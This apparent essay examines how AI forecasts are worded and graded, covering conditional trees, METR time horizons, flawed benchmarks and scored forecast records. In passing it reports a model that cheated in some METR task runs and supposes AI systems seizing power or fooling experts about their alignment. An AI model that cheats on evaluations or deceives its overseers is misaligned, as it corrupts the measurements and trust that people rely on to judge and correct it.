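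Surveys may also define the same term differently, which matters when comparing their results. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) used the same abbreviation, HLMI, for machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a much lower bar than doing every task, so an earlier date in that survey wouldn't have meant its respondents were more optimistic about AI.

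### Choosing near-term questions that bear on a distant one

Many claims can't be resolved for decades, however well they are worded, but we can look for earlier events that would change our minds about them. The Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional trees to find such events. Each branch begins with an event, and the forecaster estimates how likely the distant outcome would be if the event happens and if it doesn't. An event that would change her estimate is called a crux.

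Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of some AI catastrophe this century at 20%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030, and if it does, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 30%. These numbers already determine what she should think if the sign doesn't appear. Writing $U$ for the catastrophe and $C$ for the crux,

$$P(U \mid \text{not } C) = \frac{P(U) - P(C)\,P(U \mid C)}{1 - P(C)} = \frac{0.20 - 0.30 \times 0.30}{0.70} \approx 0.157$$

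So she should go down to about 16%. Her estimate has a 30% chance of rising by 10 points and a 70% chance of falling by about 4.3 points, which makes the expected size of the change

$$0.30 \times 10 + 0.70 \times 4.3 \approx 6 \text{ points}$$

A more dramatic event can be less useful to watch for. Suppose another warning sign would raise her estimate to 70% but has only a 1% chance of appearing. The expected change in her estimate is then about one point, because the sign almost certainly won't appear and its absence would barely change her estimate.

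The same arithmetic can expose inconsistent beliefs before any of the events happen. If she had said the crux was 60% likely and would raise the risk to 40%, that possibility alone would contribute 24 percentage points of risk. That is more than the 20% she started with, so she would have to change at least one of her numbers.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) concerns a distant outcome, that AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The researchers asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to name events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change their estimate of that outcome's probability. They turned the responses into 75 questions whose answers could be checked. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the outcome's probability.

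Much of the work was setting thresholds for vague fears. One expert worry was that AI systems would take administrative power away from people. The finished question would resolve "yes" if any of several events happened by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing assets that affect at least 1% of its population for more than a year. Another question, on power-seeking, would resolve "yes" if, by 2050, developers had to try to disable or destroy an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it did something like acquire significant resources or infiltrate key systems.

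McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Their measure is more elaborate than the expected change above, but like it, depends on how likely the forecaster thinks the event is. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all 10 popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The difference for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 was similar but not statistically significant.

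This is good evidence that popular questions are a poor guide to long-run AI risk, but weaker evidence that the new questions are good. The best of them, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, provided only about 6% of the information that a perfect question would. Eight people made the ratings, often quickly, and nobody will know whether they update as they said they would until the questions start to resolve. The method also took a lot of work, which is one reason people are interested in having language models write the questions.

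Four of the most informative questions are now public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where visitors to the forecasting platform can estimate the chance of the catastrophe both if an indicator event happens and if it doesn't. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that readers can also borrow the structure of someone else's tree and put in their own probabilities. If they still get a very different answer, the disagreement is at least partly about the probabilities. People often have different cruxes, which matters when critics try to settle a disagreement.

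### When the measure fails

A question with a precise term, a firm date and a sensible threshold can still go wrong if its measure is faulty. One of the most popular measures in AI forecasting is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates the time horizon by timing people on a set of tasks and recording which ones the AI system completes.

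Thomas Kwa, who worked on the measure, lists some of its limits in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*. A horizon of ten hours means that the system can replace ten hours of human labour half the time, not that it can work alone for ten hours, as people often assume. It usually finishes much faster than a person would. Kwa also puts the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction, and worse for recent models, so if a measured horizon is ten hours, the true value could easily be anywhere from five to twenty. A question with a threshold of eight hours might then resolve "yes" or "no" largely by luck.

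METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gives the model's time horizon as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. If someone had asked whether the horizon would exceed 24 hours, the answer would have depended on a scoring rule that the question probably didn't mention.

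Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that time horizons currently double every four months. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress at that pace. METR corrected its statistical model in March 2026, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and this cut recent values by up to 20%, which is less than six weeks of progress at the same pace. But even the smaller correction could change an answer, since a reported horizon of 12 hours could fall to 9.6, below a ten-hour threshold.

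A change in the measure can also change forecasts that rely on it. In 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its forecast for automated coding for reasons that included results from new models and a switch to a new version of METR's tasks. The trend was faster on the new version, which was one reason Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Using a better measure makes sense, but a reader could easily attribute the whole change in the forecast to faster AI progress.

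Errors in a benchmark can limit the score a system can reach. If a tenth of the listed answers are wrong, a system that solves every problem correctly will score about 90%. The answer to whether AI has reached 95% would then stay "no" however good the systems became. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

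SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, had flaws that pushed scores in both directions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its models often failed, and in February 2026 it reported that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. Because OpenAI chose these tasks for their difficulty, the rate may not apply to the rest. OpenAI also found that leading models' training data included some of the problems, which would tend to raise their scores.

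Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too high for the benchmark to separate them. If a forecasting question resolves in 2030, the benchmark it depends on may well saturate before then.

Question writers can prevent some of these problems by naming the version of the benchmark, stating how to score cheating, and providing a substitute in case the publisher abandons the benchmark. They also have to decide what happens when the publisher corrects a score. Using the first published score settles the question quickly but may make a mistake final. Waiting six months gives the publisher time to find errors, which seems better for most questions about AI because the delay does little harm. These steps don't help much if the threshold is within the measure's normal error of current scores, so it is also wise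 to set it well away from them.

### Whether the measurable questions matter

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, arguing that AI could kill everyone before machines could do every task or occupation. If so, dates for those milestones are a poor guide to when AI will become dangerous. The same objection applies to operationalising in general, because what we can define and measure may not be what we care about.

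The research on conditional trees partly supports this complaint. Superforecasters judged that the most popular questions on the platforms had very little bearing on extinction. The questions from the interviews did much better, so at least some of the problem comes from poor choice of questions.

Some claims probably can't be made fully checkable, because the more relevant a question is, the harder it often is to settle. McCaslin and colleagues, for example, ask whether an "aligned" AGI, roughly one that does what people intend, will exist by 2070. The answer depends partly on tests and partly on a survey of whether experts believe the system is aligned. Judges can look up the results, but a system that fooled the experts would pass the survey.

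A forecaster can at least test for this problem before registering a question. She can imagine that the question resolved "yes" and ask whether that would change her mind about the original claim, then do the same for "no". If neither answer would, she needs a different question. Someone who disagrees with her should try the test too. The two may find that they expect the same things to happen at AI companies and disagree only about what "by itself" means.

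## Scoring forecasts whose outcomes are known

Once the date of a yes-or-no forecast has passed, a grader can quickly look up what happened and score it. Grading a forecaster's whole record is harder, because the grader can make the same forecaster look good or bad by choosing which predictions to count, how to treat near misses and what to compare the result with.

### How to grade a record

The grader should begin by collecting every prediction, including those that haven't resolved. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Readers also need to know about the other 42, because a score based on the 69 will be misleading if most of the others concern developments that turned out slower than expected.

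The choice of predictions can determine the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what the site calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of its eleven predictions had resolved. Only one was correct, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But claims often get attention because they are extreme, so this record doesn't show that forecasts about AI are usually too optimistic. Most of the larger records suggest that forecasts are too pessimistic.

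The grader should also set the scoring rules before looking at the results. In the comments on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), readers disagreed about which score should count on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. A new paper had reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code, while the record without such help was 69.6%. One reader saw nothing in the text of a Metaculus question that excluded the higher score. Another replied that a comment under the question had banned calculators since early 2022. Two honest graders could have resolved the question differently, depending on whether they had read that comment.

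Someone other than the forecaster should grade the forecast, ideally from its original wording alone, without the forecaster's later explanations. Two graders working separately are better still, because readers can use the number of disagreements between them to gauge how much judgement went into the score.

The next step is to compare the record with a simple baseline, such as a forecast that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. Meteorologists do this with a skill score:

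$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $B$ is the forecaster's Brier score and $B_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline's score on the same questions. A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 is no better than the baseline. Measuring skill protects against padding a record with easy questions. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about ten hard questions, so she gives 50% on each and scores 0.25. She then adds 40 easy questions and puts 99% on the right answer to each. Her average falls to 0.05, which looks excellent. But a baseline with the same probabilities also scores 0.05, so her skill is zero.

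Finally, the grader should publish the misses beside the hits, with an explanation of each. Readers can then see whether the misses share a cause, such as the forecaster always expecting things too soon.

All this requires more resolved forecasts than most people have made. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would build track records faster.

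### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, produced one of the most carefully graded forecasting records. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and then joined groups that mixed the two types. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030.

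By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI. Besides MATH, the questions covered MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
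| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' probabilities average 9.7% and the experts' average 24.6%. The benchmark figures seem to be the chances of a score at least as high as the real one. If so, a calibrated forecaster will sometimes have given 10% and sometimes 90%, with an average near 50% over many questions, so a low number on one benchmark would not show poor calibration. But all the numbers are below 50%, and the superforecasters' are far below it. Still, these are not four independent failures, since rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them.

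Across the 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, even though the experts did much better on AI. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

One reason is that the four AI outcomes made up about a tenth of the questions. If the experts' Brier scores were better by 0.24 on each of those four, the superforecasters could cancel that lead by being better by less than 0.03 on each of the other 34. Many of those 34 were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and nearly everyone does well on such questions.

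The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on two questions about climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

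The comparison used experts' forecasts within their own fields, so AI specialists answered the questions about AI and climate specialists answered those about climate. The overall result for "experts" therefore combines several groups, and one group's accurate forecasts can hide another's poor ones. The results on the AI questions are more relevant to deciding whom to ask about next year's AI benchmarks, but four related outcomes are thin evidence, since someone optimistic about every technology would have done well on AI and badly on hydrogen.

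Participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat either of two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute reports weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

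These rules did well partly because little happened on so many of the questions. On AI benchmarks, a no-change forecast would have been worse than almost anyone's, so it matters which questions a baseline beats people on. The tournament also covered human extinction, and it is a separate question whether accuracy on the 38 questions shows whose extinction forecasts to believe.

### Earlier forecasts of the same benchmarks

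Forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU before. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through the platform Hypermind of the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. At the time, the best system scored about 7% on MATH. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. By the end of June 2022, a Google model had reached 50.3%.

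Some of the error may have come from the forecasting site, Hypermind. A forecaster who commented on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) said that the site limited how wide a range people could enter. He thought the limit had made little difference on MATH, where the result would very likely have been above his range anyway. On MMLU, he thought there was a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his range without the limit. Anyone who scores ranges should check whether the site let forecasters enter what they believed.

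In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and they did well. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He ranked the Metaculus crowd about level with himself, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind.

That ranking has obvious weaknesses. Steinhardt was grading himself, on two questions. The tournament had no questions about 2023, so he judged its 2024 forecasts by comparing them with newer Metaculus forecasts for the same year. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would be above the experts'. That comparison only shows how two forecasts differ, though the newer one had an extra year of information behind it. The two groups later ranked in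 the same order on the tournament questions that resolved.

Sarma and colleagues summarise the whole 2021–2023 experiment as showing that AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. Steinhardt's account is more mixed. Most of the results that fell far outside people's ranges came in the first year, when by "experts" he meant people he had talked to informally. In the second year, both results fell well within his ranges and those of the Metaculus crowd, and only Hypermind missed badly again, on MMLU.

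Not every early record showed forecasters expecting too little progress. A comment in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* describes an earlier analysis of Metaculus' AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Benchmarks in mathematics and language improved unusually fast in these years, so a record made up mainly of them will show more underestimation than a broad one.

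### The AI Digest survey

For 2025 there is a larger set of forecasts from people who expected AI to advance quickly. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for a general audience, recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines that beat people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened by the end of the year:

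| Measure | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
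| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good given how far scores moved that year, except on Cybench. Some forecasters thought AI companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The median forecast was too high only on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks held those scores down, and estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks have errors. But OpenAI's audit found that at least 16% of the tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. If OpenAI is right, a system that solved every task honestly would score at most about 84%, and faults in the benchmark partly explain why scores fell short of the forecast 88%.

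The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but partly because errors cancelled. The median of forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of later forecasts was about 10% above it. The starting value of 24% also came from OpenAI's own tests, while the eventual result came from Epoch's, which are often stricter. On Epoch's tests, o3 scored at most 18.7%.

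Revenue was the biggest miss, and the survey caused part of it. Its baseline of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. Applying that factor to $6.4 billion gives nearly $22 billion, which would have closed about 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because forecasters underestimated growth, which was actually by a factor of nearly five. The forecasters were probably more optimistic about near-term AI than almost any other group, yet they expected only about half the actual revenue.

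The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, so nobody could score the persuasion question.

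Some forecasters gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For RE-Bench, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. The average over the seven measures is 77%, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. This is less informative than an average of about 900 independent forecasts would be, because the 900 or so ranges concern only seven outcomes, and forecasts of the same outcome tend to be right or wrong together. If all the forecasters had given identical ranges, each measure would show either 0% or 100%. Most participants didn't give a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

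### The expert panel

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks new questions of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is made up of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. The panel's members mostly expect slower change than the AI Digest's readers, and the panel's near-term forecasts have been less accurate so far.

The forecast of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, came from this panel's survey in late 2025. The median expert expected 33% by the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. With 15 problems, the standard error of a 33% score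 is about 12 percentage points, so the result is poor evidence of how large the leap was. The forecast was still a clear miss, because the question was about the highest score reached.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened in April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that the panel expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

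In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a panel member, compares the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. He reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most panellists expected 4% of work tasks to involve AI by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most, but AI systems scored 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

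Todd publishes his own misses, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. An OpenAI system seems to have done so in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated the proof yet. A grader would have to decide whether an unvalidated proof counts.

Grading these forecasts in October has the same bias as grading long-range questions early, since a forecast can be shown to be too low at any time but can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. Todd says his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too high, but it can't count as a miss yet. Misses as large as the one on FrontierMath will still be misses at the deadline. The overall record is less certain to look so one-sided, especially since Todd also reports that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on growth or employment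 by now.

### How fast *AI 2027* came true

A scenario can't be scored like a set of probabilities, because it gives only one course of events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, instead estimate how fast events moved compared with the scenario. If something took twice as long as predicted, the pace is 0.5. For example, the leading company in the scenario was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

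The authors concluded in February 2026 that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The number depends heavily on how they averaged. When they grouped the predictions by subject and averaged the groups, they got between 58% and 66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

The difference arises because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Suppose those seven had a pace of 1, and the other eight, spread over three subjects, had a pace of 0.5. The average over predictions is

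$$\frac{7 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.5}{15} \approx 0.73$$

But if each of the four subjects counts equally, computing power gets a quarter of the weight, and the average is

$$\frac{1 + 3 \times 0.5}{4} \approx 0.63$$

The AI Futures Project prefers the average over subjects because its members are mainly unsure how capable a system will be for a given amount of computation, and predictions about computation don't reduce that uncertainty. This reason is sensible, but it would be more convincing if they had chosen the method before seeing how each one scored. They were right to report the results of both methods.

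The choice of averaging method moves the end of the scenario by about a year. In the scenario, AI systems go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The same arithmetic with the 84% median gives roughly May 2027 to mid-2028.

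The press reported little of this. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that progress towards AGI had been about two-thirds as fast as forecast. The article omits the alternative averages, and its phrase "progress towards AGI" is too broad for a result based on 15 measurements, nearly half of them about hardware.

For one item, it is also unclear which prediction to score. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so it seems fairer to score its curve and report the 1.04 figure as information about the model.

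The verdicts on the descriptive passages depend even more on judgement. The scenario said that AI systems in 2025 would "function more like employees", and its authors call this fairly accurate. AI Forecast Ledger counts the claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. The wording differs a little, but both claims are loose enough that the verdict could depend on how generous the grader is. The authors show no sign of inflating their grades. They admit that the race between companies was closer than they had predicted. They also call one passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, "an easy one" because it was already true when they published it, though a simple count of the passages marked correct would still give them credit for it.

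Later evidence fits the scenario better. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their preliminary estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines. In November their timelines shortened sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI system that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected such a system soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

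The February grade combined benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other measures, while the November figure covers only how much AI speeds up AI research, so the change from 65% to more than 100% is not a rise in a single series. The November figure also rests on an estimate that METR thinks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In February, the authors judged AI's speedup of AI research to be behind schedule, partly because they had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. A new measurement could move the grade again without any change in the pace of AI.

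### Scorecards without probabilities

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. Half credit made the most difference for the predictions made in 2025, when there were two hits, five partials and three misses. It raises that year's score from 20% to 45%.

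The report rightly argues that its 48% hit rate shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because most of its predictions were about unusual events, such as a particular company takeover collapsing. But the predictions carry no probabilities, so we can't tell what the right comparison would be. Getting 33 out of 69 right would be remarkable if outsiders had thought each event 15% likely at the time, but ordinary if they had thought each 50% likely. Future editions could state a probability for each prediction, or a forecasting platform could assign one when the report comes out.

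Many of the missed forecasts had the direction right but were too early. In 2018 the forecasters predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The forecasters still count this as a miss, and they should, because otherwise they could call almost any prediction correct by waiting long enough.

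They also publish every verdict with its justification, so that others can check the work. A table that breaks down the 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024 by subject includes only 57 of them, leaving out one hit and one miss. The omission hardly affects the conclusions, but the subject scores are fragile anyway. The low score of 38% for geopolitics, for example, comes from only four predictions.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) argues that AGI by 2027 is plausible. After a year, Nathan Delisle checked its estimates of growth in computation and algorithms and found the pace roughly right. Jamie Harris evaluated the essay's claims more broadly in March 2026. A scorecard published around the essay's second anniversary divides the essay into eight predictions and marks three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

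"On track" is a weaker verdict than a hit, so reporting these results as a score of three out of four would be wrong. The essay's main prediction, that AI systems will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, is still open. Interim verdicts can also go out of date quickly. The scorecard rates AI revenue as well behind the essay's sketch of about $100 billion a year, based on spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic. According to Todd's figures, the two together had reached $100 billion by July.

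The one "wrong" verdict concerns open models, which anyone can download and run. Aschenbrenner expected them to fade as leading companies kept their methods secret, but by mid-2026 the best of them were only three to six months behind, according to the scorecard. A critic replied that this was at most a partial miss, because the gap was still large enough for the leading companies to keep an advantage. The disagreement is about what "fade" meant. The grader had chosen the meaning that a careful reader in 2024 would have taken from the essay, and had said that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models would change the verdict. Critics who reject that reading can therefore see exactly where they disagree with the grader.

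### Grading the reasons

A forecaster can be right for the wrong reason. Someone who expected a benchmark score to rise because of better prompts, when the real cause was larger models, may do badly next year with the same method. Reviewers can detect this error from a written explanation of the forecast, but not from the outcome of a single question.

Steinhardt checked his reasoning as well as his results. Before forecasting MATH, he had listed likely improvements and how many percentage points each might add, and found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was 18. A larger model probably supplied about six of those points, as he had expected. He thinks a good part of the rest came from training the model on solutions written out step by step. He had allowed for better step-by-step reasoning, but probably expected it to come from a finished model rather than through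 training. He had also forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. He rated his reasoning on MATH as good but not great, although the result was near the middle of his range.

With only two resolved forecasts, the forecaster learned more from this comparison than he could have from the scores. It is also the easiest part of a record to grade generously, because the grader has to estimate how much each cause contributed, and here the forecaster graded himself. An outside grader would need his written reasons and some knowledge of how the winning system was built, and companies increasingly keep such details secret.

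A forecast can also have good reasons and a poor answer. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report was right that growing computation would drive AI progress, and that most of the critics who challenged its assumptions were wrong. Yet the article says the report's date for AGI, in the 2050s, was about 20 years too late. The article could judge the reasons against several years of evidence, but it had to judge the date against newer forecasts because AGI had not yet arrived.

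## Judging forecasts that will not resolve for decades

Nobody can score a forecast about 2060 until 2060. Until then, readers can judge it by how past long-range forecasts turned out, the forecaster's record on short-range questions, how well she predicts what other skilled forecasters will say, or whether her probabilities contradict each other. These checks all provide some evidence, but much less than the outcome would.

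### Long-range forecasts from the past

The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year given a 50% chance if there was one, and the median expert's answer if the prediction came from a group. If someone gave a date only for AI somewhat below or far above human level, he used that date unadjusted.

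The predicted dates were often 50 years apart, so if AI does arrive, at least one of any two predictions that far apart will be wrong by 25 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that they predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be tested fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. There was more support for the second, that AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years in the future.

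Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016) pointed out that the pair's data didn't record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column about whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Ray Kurzweil and several others were in both the supposed expert and non-expert groups. AI Impacts could find the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their spreadsheet, and they agreed that they had made it.

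Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's occupation. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it, so this difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more.

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and they looked much like the other 80. But we can't use those failures to estimate how many of the 80 will turn out right, because until AI with human abilities arrives, a prediction of its date can only fail or stay open.

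Some long-range forecasts about other subjects have already come due. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on their accuracy for Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. He found no study of a large and varied set of forecasts looking at least ten years ahead without serious flaws. Many forecasts were too vague to grade. For example, one from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard given for how accurate they had to be. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and most forecasts had no simple baseline for comparison. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study, but advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

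Even precise forecasts can be hard to grade. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so the forecast was off by less than 3%. But the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overestimated the rise by nearly a quarter (53 parts per million instead of 43). Both grades are correct, but the second is a better measure of the forecaster's skill, because anyone could have looked up the starting level.

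Accuracy also seems to vary a lot between fields. Richard Albright asked eight judges to grade the 100 technology forecasts in a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener (discussed in Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). The judges considered fewer than half of the forecasts correct and on time, but about 80% of those about computers and communication. The higher figure offers AI forecasters some reassurance only if forecasting AGI is like forecasting cheaper computers, and forecasting AGI might be more like forecasting a medical breakthrough.

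People who cite old predictions usually choose ones that support their view of forecasting. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this by choosing forecasters before knowing their results. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), he explains that he chose them because they had thought hard about technology but weren't famous for being right about it. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports that their non-fiction predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

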